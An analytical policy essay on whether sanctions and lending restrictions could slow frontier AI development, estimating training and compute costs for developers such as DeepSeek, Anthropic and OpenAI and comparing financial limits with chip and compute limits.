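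*The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) compared Russian companies sanctioned after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine with similar companies that were not sanctioned. The sanctioned companies lost more than half of their assets and about a third of their employees relative to the others. But sanctioned companies that the Russian government considered strategic did much better, which suggests that the government protected them. The Chinese government would probably treat DeepSeek or Huawei as strategic, and it has more money than the Russian government to protect them.

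### Ways around the dollar

Iran's oil trade shows that a determined buyer and seller can trade without dollars. Chinese refiners usually pay for Iranian oil in yuan through small local banks that have no connection to the dollar system and charge high fees, a refinery source told S&P Global. The Levant Files' *Economic D-Day, Aimed at a Dollar That Is No Longer There* (2026) argues that threatening to expel such banks from the dollar system achieves little because they barely use it.

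Shell companies are another defense against sanctions. Iran has been quick to set up new front companies when the US sanctions existing ones (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Treasury identified nearly $15 billion in activity from January 2025 to August 2026 that it considered potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). That is about $25 million a day. If it had all passed through CHIPS, it would have been one of every 80,000 dollars the system handled.

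Larger companies have more to lose from sanctions. By late April 2026 the US had imposed full blocking sanctions on a refinery belonging to Hengli, a major Chinese petrochemical group. Hengli said it was operating normally and had enough crude oil for more than three months, according to Asia Times. A month later Howe and Chen (2026) reported that Hengli had redirected its petrochemical sales to the Chinese market, and that traders expected it to rely more on sanctioned oil. Hengli stayed open but had fewer customers and suppliers to choose from.

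China responded on May 2 by forbidding compliance with the sanctions on Hengli and other refiners, the first such order under rules it adopted in 2021 (Baker McKenzie 2026). A Chinese bank with a New York branch could therefore be punished by either government for obeying the other. Refinery sources told S&P Global that banks with international exposure would probably avoid Iranian business anyway, and that banks could apply to Beijing for exemptions.

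China has built its own payment network, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), for ordinary trade in yuan. A bank that joins directly can settle yuan payments without a New York correspondent. FXC Intelligence (2026) counts 194 direct participants and 1,597 banks that connect through them. CIPS handled RMB674 billion (about $99 billion) a day in May 2026. The dollar network CHIPS was handling about 22 times as much earlier that year.

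CIPS still uses Swift for many of its messages. Paying in yuan gives a bank only partial protection, because secondary sanctions can punish it for the customers it serves, whatever the currency. China and Russia had already moved most of their trade out of dollars, but Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, reports that the threat of US sanctions was slowing payments between them as Chinese banks tightened their checks and used intermediaries.

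An AI developer would find some of Iran's methods harder to copy. Traders can disguise where oil comes from because oil from different countries is similar, while Nvidia can require distributors to track the chips it designs. A shell company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia would also have to hide the cluster's real user for months, not just during one delivery. But rented computing doesn't cross a border as cargo, so customs officers couldn't inspect it.

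### Whether heavy use wears the tool out

Every use of dollar sanctions gives other countries a reason to prepare for the next one. CIPS traffic reached a record average of RMB920.5 billion a day in March 2026, after the US attacked Iran and threatened more sanctions. The share of CIPS's indirect participants based outside mainland China rose from 57% in early 2020 to 65% in early 2026. Once a bank has connected to CIPS, it can use the system more easily in a later crisis, so connections made to prepare for oil sanctions could also help a sanctioned AI developer.

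The dollar has lost little ground so far, which weighs against this worry. By May, CIPS traffic had fallen 27% from its March average and was only 5% higher than a year earlier. The value of payments through CHIPS grew 9% in 2025. The dollar's share of international payments in June 2026 was 59.1%, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Offshore Renminbi (RMB) payment flows and clearing centres* (2026). FXC Intelligence puts the dollar's share at 51% and the yuan's below 3%. Its dollar figure is probably lower because it includes payments within the euro area. *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* (Greene, 2026) finds that China's dependence on dollars and its underdeveloped financial markets still limit the yuan's influence.

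Both sides are partly right, because it is mainly the likely targets of sanctions who stop using dollars. Most of the world can keep using dollars while Iran's oil buyers abandon them. A Chinese developer that expects sanctions can do the same by repaying dollar loans early, moving its deposits and finding a small bank to handle imports. Years of threats would therefore make it less effective to cut that developer off from dollars, even if the dollar remained dominant elsewhere.

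Politics may limit financial sanctions before any erosion of their power does. To isolate a large Chinese developer, the US might have to threaten the large Chinese banks that serve it. Former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the US went too far against Iran's Chinese partners, Beijing might cancel or postpone a visit by President Xi Jinping. According to Fortune (2026), China's major banks and companies have objected to US sanctions but generally complied because they are exposed to the US-dominated financial system. Cutting one of them off would also hurt the American companies and investors that do business with it.

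### When a cut-off would stop a developer

Suppose Cedar earns all its revenue in yuan. It spends 60% of its budget on Chinese staff, electricity and chips, and the other 40% on foreign chips and cloud services. The effect of full blocking sanctions depends on how the foreign suppliers respond.

| Suppliers' response | Effect on Cedar |
|---|---|
| All accept yuan through a small bank that charges 5% | Costs rise by 2% |
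| Half refuse to deal with Cedar | Cedar loses 20% of what it used to buy |
| All refuse | Cedar loses 40% of what it used to buy |

Cedar would keep the yuan it could no longer spend abroad, and could use it to buy Chinese chips if any were available. The sanctions would therefore become less effective as China's chip industry grew.

Blocking sanctions forbid the sale itself, so American suppliers would have to refuse to sell to Cedar whatever currency it offered. Export licensing already restricts many of those sales, so blocking Cedar might change little for the best Nvidia chips. It would have more effect on overseas cloud services, because export controls cover the sale of a chip more clearly than the rental of one already in Malaysia. A foreign cloud company with American customers, lenders or chip suppliers would probably drop Cedar to avoid losing them.

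Sanctions could stop a developer outright if it earned its revenue and owed its debts in dollars, and trained its models on chips rented abroad. A startup that had moved from China to Singapore to attract American investors and customers might fit this description. Its bank could freeze its accounts within a day, and it would have no domestic business to sustain it.

Full blocking sanctions would threaten ByteDance's dollar loan, overseas data centers and foreign advertising revenue, but the company would keep its large Chinese business. DeepSeek, which raised its money in yuan from mostly Chinese investors, would probably continue training. The US might have more effect on DeepSeek's next funding round by threatening its shareholders, since CATL sells batteries around the world and Tencent owns stakes in foreign game companies. If those shareholders withdrew, state investors with little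 foreign business could replace them.

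## What it costs to stay near the frontier, and who can pay alone

How much those state investors would have to supply depends on what DeepSeek wanted to pay for. DeepSeek put the cost of a single training run, for its V3 model, at about $5.6 million. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which covered research, training and serving customers, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

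The cost of staying near the frontier can be measured in three ways. The narrowest measure is the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. A year of research and training also includes experiments, generated training data and unreleased models. The whole fleet of chips also includes those that serve users.

### The final training run

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs, including energy and chip depreciation, had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If that growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to Epoch AI.

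Growth since then seems to have been slower. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that the record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. Over those 40 months, that is

10^(12 ÷ 40) = 2.0 times a year.

Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced an 18-fold rise. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at about $40 million, so the record is now around $400 million. If the record keeps doubling every year, it will pass $1 billion in late 2027, and the forecast could still come true. The true record may also be higher than this estimate, because developers publish less about their models than they used to.

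DeepSeek's technical report for V3 shows how it got a much smaller number:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million.

V3's training run took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips about 57 days. That number of chip-hours is believable, because the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations imply that the chips ran at about a third of their standard maximum speed, near the top of the normal range for training.

But the figure assumes chips rented at $2 an hour, so it leaves out most of the cost of buying a cluster. Renting the same chips for a full year would have cost $36 million. The figure also excludes staff and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and experiments. In 2026 DeepSeek raised about $23 billion, roughly 4,000 times the cost of the V3 run.

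### A year of research and the whole fleet

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of a developer's research and training budget goes to the final runs of released models. It uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI, and IPO documents for MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
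|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

If DeepSeek's share was in this range, the research and training compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. The shares are uncertain, partly because Denain and Wu had to make assumptions about how efficiently the Chinese companies used their chips and what they paid for them. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without it.

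Serving users costs billions more. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, including about $4.1 billion for research and training, according to Epoch AI. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Adding the third quarter brings the total to $18.8 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will come to about $29 billion, more than four times the 2025 figure. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds the same pace of growth since 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million.

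OpenAI is larger but growing more slowly. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 at $50 billion, triple the 2025 amount, which would have been about $17 billion. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are consistent with that figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's total costs that year at $34 billion and reports that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

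The companies have not said how they divide their 2026 computing between research and customers. The table assumes that research and training take 40% to 60% of it.

| Cost | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive final run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $400 million |
| Year of research and training compute | Anthropic: $4.1 billion | Anthropic: $11–17 billion; OpenAI: $20–30 billion |
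| All computing, including serving users | Anthropic: $6.8 billion; OpenAI: about $17 billion | Anthropic: about $29 billion; OpenAI: about $50 billion |

These are mostly yearly bills for rented computing, but whoever builds the data centers needs the money much sooner. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, which would cost roughly $72 billion to build at that price.

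### What a follower pays

A developer's lag is the number of months between the leader reaching some level of ability and the developer matching it. "Near the frontier" could reasonably mean a lag of 6 months or 12, and the two differ greatly in cost.

Two things make following cheaper. The leader spent less when it reached the older level, and better methods have since reduced the cost of getting there. For a lag of *L* months,

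follower's yearly cost = leader's yearly cost *L* months ago ÷ *k*^(*L* ÷ 12),

where *k* is the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *k* about 2.8. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites a rate of 10, but for the price of using a model of fixed ability. That price can fall for reasons that don't make training cheaper, such as competition between sellers, so 10 is probably too high for training.

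Suppose the leading developer now spends $20 billion a year on research and training, and that this spending has tripled every year, as OpenAI's total computing has.

| Lag | Leader's yearly cost at that time | Follower's cost now, *k* = 2.8 | Follower's cost now, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 months | $11.5 billion | $6.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
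| 12 months | $6.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $670 million |
| 24 months | $2.2 billion | $280 million | $22 million |

At the slower rate, a developer that accepts a one-year lag pays 12% of what the leader pays. But keeping the same lag gets more expensive as the leader spends more. If the leader's budget continued to triple each year, the follower's $2.4 billion would become $7.1 billion in 2027 and $21 billion in 2028. The leaders may not be able to keep up that pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only about 2.5 times a year, so developers whose computing power triples each year need a growing share of the supply.

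The formula may still overestimate what followers pay. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI. The formula implies that staying this close costs about $6 billion a year at the slower rate, nearly 30 times what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. Z.ai was trying to raise only $5 billion in September 2026, so it was probably spending far less than $6 billion a year. Z.ai may be further behind in other skills, but it could also have saved money by learning from the leaders.

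### Learning from a leader's models

One way to learn from a leader is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost

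13 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $390,000.

Even if the answers were ten times as long, their cost would be under 3% of MiniMax's research and training compute. Distillation can replace some of the work of producing good examples, but the developer still has to train its model. The leader can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private, and copying a model's answers is a poor way to overtake it.

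Followers also learn from published papers, rumors and knowing that something works. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should need fewer experiments and could spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is inconclusive.

Downloading a model is an even cheaper way to follow. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run it or train it further. A government with no AI developer of its own could use GLM-5.3 and be 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities without paying for a training run. But it would still have to pay for the chips to run the model, and it would depend on Z.ai or another developer to publish the next one.

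### Who could pay without outside money

The table below compares each actor's own yearly cash with three levels of spending: $50 billion for a fleet the size of OpenAI's, $20 billion for research and training at the frontier, and $2.4 billion for research and training a year behind it. Spending on AI computing has not been subtracted from the cash figures.

| Actor | Own cash each year | Highest level it could pay for | What could still stop it |
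|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta | More than $100 billion each | Leading fleet | Power and chip supply |
| Anthropic | About $49 billion at its third-quarter rate | Frontier research, and its own current fleet | Suppliers that are also competitors |
| OpenAI | None in 2025; unclear in 2026 | Unclear | Suppliers that are also competitors |
| Gulf funds together | $39 billion to $136 billion | Frontier research; a leading fleet if they put AI first | US chip licenses, staff |
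| ByteDance or Tencent | Roughly $40 billion to $50 billion each | Frontier research, perhaps a leading fleet | Advanced chips |
| US or Chinese government | Trillions in public spending | Leading fleet | Staff; for China, advanced chips |
| Medium-sized state, such as the UK | More than $1.5 trillion in public spending | Frontier research, for just over 1% of its budget | Chips, power, staff |
| Individual with $200 billion in shares | $10 billion before tax, by selling 5% a year | A lag of 6 to 12 months | Chips, staff |

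The higher Gulf figure assumes that the funds put everything into AI, and ByteDance's figure is profit, not cash flow. Public spending is not spare cash either, because a government would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut something else.

The $49 billion figure for Anthropic is four times the sum of its third-quarter adjusted operating profit, $2.46 billion, and its computing bill for that quarter. Its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so its ability to pay for its own computing is very new. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at +$3.9 billion.

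OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Its revenue has since grown to about $70 billion a year, compared with $81 billion at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI's current revenue exceeds its expected computing bill for 2026, but it earned less earlier in the year and has other costs.

Paying this year's bill is also much easier than paying for new computing capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. It is relying on other companies' money for some of the new capacity. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from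 Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total of $77 billion would build about two gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's construction plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But those plans depend on outside debt backed by Broadcom and Google, so they are better evidence that Anthropic can find backers than that it could pay alone.

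A rich individual can also pay for one year more easily than for several. By the formula, the RMB20 billion (about $3 billion) that Liang Wenfeng put into DeepSeek would cover the research and training needed to stay 12 months behind the frontier in 2026, but less than half of the following year's.

### Chips, power and staff

Even ample funds can do little to protect a developer from high prices when computing is scarce, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity that it said costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. This spending turned an operating profit in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

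Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's computing and also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first, as Forlini reports. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns xAI. A newcomer with the same money might get worse terms, because it would have no record as a customer and the suppliers would not already own shares in it.

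The newcomer would not quickly solve its problem by building its own data center, because it would need a site with enough electricity, and then chips that other companies may have ordered years ahead.

Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. A government could afford this, but it would have to pay far more than normal public salaries and would have no shares to offer. Rich individuals can offer shares, although experienced researchers might still prefer a company that already has the chips.

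## Whether financial restraint would slow the frontier or move it

A rule that cuts off a developer's funding slows AI only if the money stays lost and no one else soon trains an equally capable model. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much would stay lost.

### How much spending a rule could remove

The fall in total spending on AI infrastructure is the sum, over every source of money, of

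share × fraction bound × (1 − fraction replaced).

- The share is how much of all spending the source pays for before the rule.
- The fraction bound is how much of that source's money the rule stops.
- The fraction replaced is how much of the stopped money borrowers find elsewhere. Only money new to the industry counts. If one data center outbids another for a fund's last $1 billion, the industry has replaced nothing.

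Suppose landlords' and neoclouds' borrowing pays for 20% of spending. If a rule stops 30% of that borrowing and the borrowers replace half of what they lose, total spending falls by 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3%.

The table applies the formula to three rules that forbid new AI funding rather than make it more expensive. The shares lie within the estimated ranges for 2026. The fractions "bound" and "replaced" are guesses based on who has bought AI debt and equity so far.

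| Source and share of spending | US banks alone | US banks, insurers and pension funds | Same rules in the main Western centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash, 55% | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Hyperscalers' borrowing, 15% | 10% bound, 90% replaced | 40% bound, 70% replaced | 70% bound, 50% replaced |
| Hyperscalers' new equity, 5% | Not bound | 20% bound, 90% replaced | 35% bound, 80% replaced |
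| Borrowing by landlords, neoclouds and others, 20% | 30% bound, 50% replaced | 60% bound, 40% replaced | 85% bound, 20% replaced |
| Equity in landlords, neoclouds and others, 5% | Not bound | 30% bound, 50% replaced | 50% bound, 40% replaced |
| **Fall in total spending** | **3%** | **10%** | **21%** |

A rule on US banks alone barely affects hyperscalers, because banks resell most of the bonds hyperscalers issue. Landlords lose construction loans and credit funds lose their bank lines, but foreign banks and insurers can fill much of the gap. Extending the rule to insurers and pension funds removes many buyers of long-term debt. The last column assumes that the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Japan adopt the same rules. (Japan is not Western, but its banks have led some of the largest loans.) Even then, borrowers could turn to mutual funds, wealthy individuals, Gulf funds, other Asian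 banks, and customers who pay in advance.

Outside money pays for 45% of spending in this example, so a rule that stopped all of it could cut spending by at most 45%. The results also depend heavily on how much of the lost funding borrowers replace. In the second case, the rules stop funding worth 20.5% of all spending. If borrowers replaced a third of it, about the leakage that economists measured for UK banks, spending would fall by 14%. If they replaced 90%, it would fall by 2%.

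Two studies of other industries reached opposite conclusions about whether firms can replace lost funding. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department began pressing some banks in 2013 to drop legal businesses such as gun sellers and online gambling sites. The targeted banks cut the credit they had promised to small and medium-sized firms in these industries by 10%, but did not cut credit to large ones. Most affected firms replaced the money at other banks on similar terms, and their investment did not change. Large, profitable firms arranged extra credit, perhaps in case their banks dropped them later.

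Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that other lenders replaced much less of the lost financing when banks stopped funding coal. Power plants were more likely to close if their owners depended on those banks. The published paper estimated that the policies had prevented 0.62 gigatons of carbon emissions, down from about one gigaton in an early draft.

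The Justice Department left many banks free to lend, and Sachdeva and colleagues caution that the result might have been different if it had targeted all of them. The University of Rochester reports their conclusion that such restrictions fail unless they are broad and coordinated. A large data center, like a coal plant, needs a lot of money for a long time, but lenders have more reason to enter the AI market because it is growing. Microsoft could probably replace a lender as easily as most of the Choke Point firms did, while a data center landlord with a financially weak tenant might struggle to, as the coal companies did.

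### From lost spending to lost time

If spending is growing, a cut delays the date at which it reaches any given level. The delay in years is

ln(1 ÷ (1 − cut)) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth).

Hyperscalers' cash capex has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, the three rules would delay spending by about three weeks, two months and five months. Growth may be slowing, though. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that investors expect a handful of hyperscalers to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At 25% growth, the same rules would delay spending by about seven weeks, six months and a year.

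These delays would take time to appear. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year, a $3 billion data center one to two years, and a $10 billion to $30 billion site two to three years. If a regulator blocked the loan for one of those larger sites in January 2027, the loss of computing power would not be felt until 2029 or 2030, and sites that already had funding would still open.

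How much a spending delay slows the models themselves is less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on training compute and algorithms. In this model, investment in computing also helps researchers find better algorithms, so slower growth in computing holds back progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic research. But the model assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without more computing. If it can, a cut in spending would matter less.

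### Why the leader might not slow down

Total spending can fall without slowing the leading developer. Suppose Elm spends $50 billion a year on computing, all from its parent company's profits. Fir spends $30 billion, some of it borrowed, and Hazel spends $20 billion renting from neoclouds. A lending rule cuts Fir's spending by $6 billion and Hazel's by $10 billion. The industry's spending falls by 16%, but Elm trains its next model on schedule, and its share of the spending rises from 50% to about 60%.

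The rule would do more if Fir were the leader. Suppose it delays Fir's next model by nine months, and Elm is three months behind Fir. Elm reaches the same level three months after Fir would have, so the frontier loses three months instead of nine. In general, the delay to the frontier is the smaller of

- the delay to the leader, and
- the lag of the closest developer that the rule does not slow.

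OpenAI relies on outside money, but Google DeepMind's parent mostly does not. If OpenAI were ahead, even a severe financial rule could delay the frontier by no more than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind.

Lenders were already treating strong and weak borrowers differently in late 2026. Morgan Stanley's strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their plans despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with lower credit ratings might have to limit their spending, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) found the sharpest pullback among neoclouds and standalone data-center operators. But even a weak borrower can sometimes replace one kind of debt with another. The neocloud Nebius gave up on a high-yield bond in October but got a $3.5 billion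 secured loan from Citigroup the same month.

A financial rule would probably not eliminate independent developers, because hyperscalers can build data centers with their own cash and rent them out. Anthropic, for example, could still rent computing power from Amazon and Google, but it would have fewer alternatives if they raised their prices or put their own models first. Having fewer competitors might also reduce the pressure on the leader to spend, which would slow the frontier a little, though it is hard to guess how much.

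The shortage of chips weakens the rule further. Suppose buyers want 130,000 chips and manufacturers can make only 100,000. A rule that cuts demand by 21% reduces it to about 103,000, so manufacturers still sell every chip. Hyperscalers buy the chips that neoclouds can no longer afford, and total computing power stays the same. In this example, demand would have to fall by more than 23% before any chips went unsold. Ma cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who described neocloud demand as "off the charts" but capital as scarce. If he is right, some buyers with capital are getting chips that neoclouds would otherwise have bought.

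Over a longer period, weaker demand could lead manufacturers to add less capacity. But Epoch AI puts the lead time for a new cutting-edge chip factory at four to five years, so this would do little to slow the next few generations of models.

### Does credit set the pace?

Brill's November 2026 article on hyperscaler debt carried the summary "Credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution." In the article, Brill argues more modestly that the pace of infrastructure investment depends partly on whether debt markets stay willing to lend.

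His forecast of a $200 billion cash shortfall at the hyperscalers in 2027 supports that version. If they could raise no outside money and did not touch their reserves, they would have to cut their planned spending from just over $1 trillion to roughly the $800 billion they expected to spend in 2026. On these numbers, the hyperscalers need outside money to increase spending in 2027, but not to keep building at the 2026 pace.

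The strongest companies also have plenty of room to borrow if lenders are willing. Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. The new debt is about 1.1 times the new earnings, far below the six-times marker in the 2013 lending guidance. However, EBITDA overstates the cash available for repayments because it doesn't subtract capital expenditure.

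A recent fall in AI borrowing provides a partial test of the claim. Parekh shows worldwide AI debt issuance falling 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. If credit closely controlled the pace, the hyperscalers would probably have cut their plans, but in October they still planned to increase spending. The test is weak because construction in September used money that companies had raised earlier, and because large deals soon returned, including $40 billion of debt for SpaceX, as Ma reports.

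High borrowing costs seem to have had little effect even on some riskier projects. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds with 7.875% interest at 98.5 cents on the dollar, a discount that cost it about $35 million. 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* reports that no major deal had been withdrawn by then, and quotes Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, who said many companies cared more about opening capacity quickly than about the cost of money. But for some projects, the cost of borrowing was close to what they expected to earn.

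The claim looks stronger when lenders refuse to lend at all. Reuters reported that by early November some lenders were reluctant to finance new deals, even with backing from companies such as Anthropic and Google. Ma reports that a large European bank was close to its limit for the whole sector. Meta planned to raise $95 billion of equity and said it wanted to do so before other companies used up the available capital. Demand for loans is still growing. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026.

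Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, goes further than Brill. Money may well be the bottleneck for a neocloud that has customers but cannot get a loan, though this is less likely for Microsoft. Higher yields also attract some lenders back. Brill writes that his team is holding cash to invest as AI bonds get cheaper. A government that wanted to keep credit scarce would have to stop investors like him from buying.

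### Would development move abroad?

A US rule could shift chips, money or researchers from American developers to foreign ones, or it could only slow the Americans down while foreign developers caught up. Both would reduce the American lead, but only the first would speed up foreign development.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that restraint would bind countries that comply and leave their rivals free. The argument is about limits on AI development in general, not finance, and rests on three main premises:

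- Methods are public and computing is for sale, so no single country can control which capabilities exist.
- Outsiders cannot tell a training run from other computing, so they cannot verify that a country is complying.
- AI brings military power as well as profit, so countries have a strong reason to break any agreement that limits it.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to develop a capable model. That may be true of a small model, but frontier research costs billions of dollars a year, and the best chips come from a few suppliers that the US can influence. The second premise is more plausible for a data center's use than for its existence. A government would have trouble hiding a campus that uses as much electricity as a city, but it could lie about what the campus was for, such as by claiming that it ran weather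 forecasts.

China's funding partly supports Koonin's conclusion, because ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek can raise most of their money from sources that a US rule does not bind. But money does not seem to be their main constraint. If American neoclouds gave up their Nvidia chips, export controls would still keep the best chips out of China, and most would probably go to American hyperscalers. Development in the Gulf also depends on chips that need US licenses. A financial rule is therefore more likely to move development from one American company to another than to Beijing or Abu Dhabi, at least while the export controls hold.

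The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped entirely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would advance more slowly with weaker American models to learn from and less advanced secrets to steal.

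If China now advances as fast as the US, these estimates imply that it would move at between a third and two-thirds of its current speed without learning from American models, because it would need 12 months to cover four to eight months of American progress. The table assumes that the true figure is half and that the American lead is six months. It shows how long the lead would last, compared with how long it would last if China learned nothing from American models.

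| US slowdown | China learns nothing from the US | Half of China's speed comes from the US |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 30 months | 60 months |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 12 months |

In the first row, the US loses 20% of its speed. China would catch up by 0.2 months each month if it learned nothing from the US, but by only 0.1 if it slowed by 10%. The table leaves out theft, changes in chip supply and any increase in Chinese spending. But it suggests that under either assumption, a mild slowdown, the most that finance seems likely to produce, would take years to erase the US lead. The dispute over how much China learns from the US matters most for a complete halt.

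Evidence for the AI Futures Project's main premise is indirect. MiniMax allegedly collected millions of Claude's answers, which would show that at least one developer thought copying was worthwhile. Z.ai has stayed close to the frontier in cyber capabilities, probably on a small budget, but either learning from American models or good engineering could explain that. A better test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind after American developers keep their best models private for several months.

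Koonin's point about public methods also partly supports the AI Futures Project's argument. If Chinese developers learn from published American research, slower American research would leave them with less to learn. They could run more of their own experiments, but those would use chips they are already short of.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts parts of both arguments. He is more optimistic about restraint within a country than between countries, because a national government can bind all its companies. He also worries that restraint could let authoritarian countries gain ground. Western financial coordination would ease this problem only slightly, because it would stop American developers from borrowing from European lenders without restricting Chinese state banks.

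### Finance compared with chips and training runs

A government could instead limit the chips that developers buy or what they do with them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, distinguishes four targets: serving users, individual training runs, research computing as a whole, and the data centers and chips that all three use. Financial limits act one step before the last target, on the money that pays for the data centers and chips.

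| What the rule limits | Does it bind a developer with its own cash? | Does it separate research from serving users? | How soon it acts | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | No | No | One to three years for new data centers | Financial regulators and lending records |
| Chip sales | Yes | No | About half a year | Control of suppliers and resale |
| Research computing | Yes | Yes | At once | Auditors inside developers |
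| Single training runs | Yes | Yes | At once | Auditors who can measure each run |

The biggest advantage of a chip limit is that it applies whether chips are bought with Alphabet's cash or CoreWeave's loans. Carlsmith considers the narrow supply chain for AI computing a significant source of leverage. But a chip limit does not affect chips that developers already have, and, like financial restraint, it lets them decide how much computing goes to research.

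A limit on research computing can affect the frontier much more than a financial limit, without reducing anyone's spending. The AI Futures Project suggests making developers use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses half for research. Under this rule, it would have 5,000 left for improving its models. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5,000 chips, so the effective cut would be 80%, from 50,000 chips to 10,000. If a financial rule instead took away 21,000 of the developer's chips, it could still use 50,000 for research by turning away customers.

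A cap on single training runs is narrower than limits on total research computing, since final runs use only a small part of that total. felipecalerof recommends such a cap mainly as a backup to limits on the total. Without those limits, developers could use the rest of their research computing to find better algorithms.

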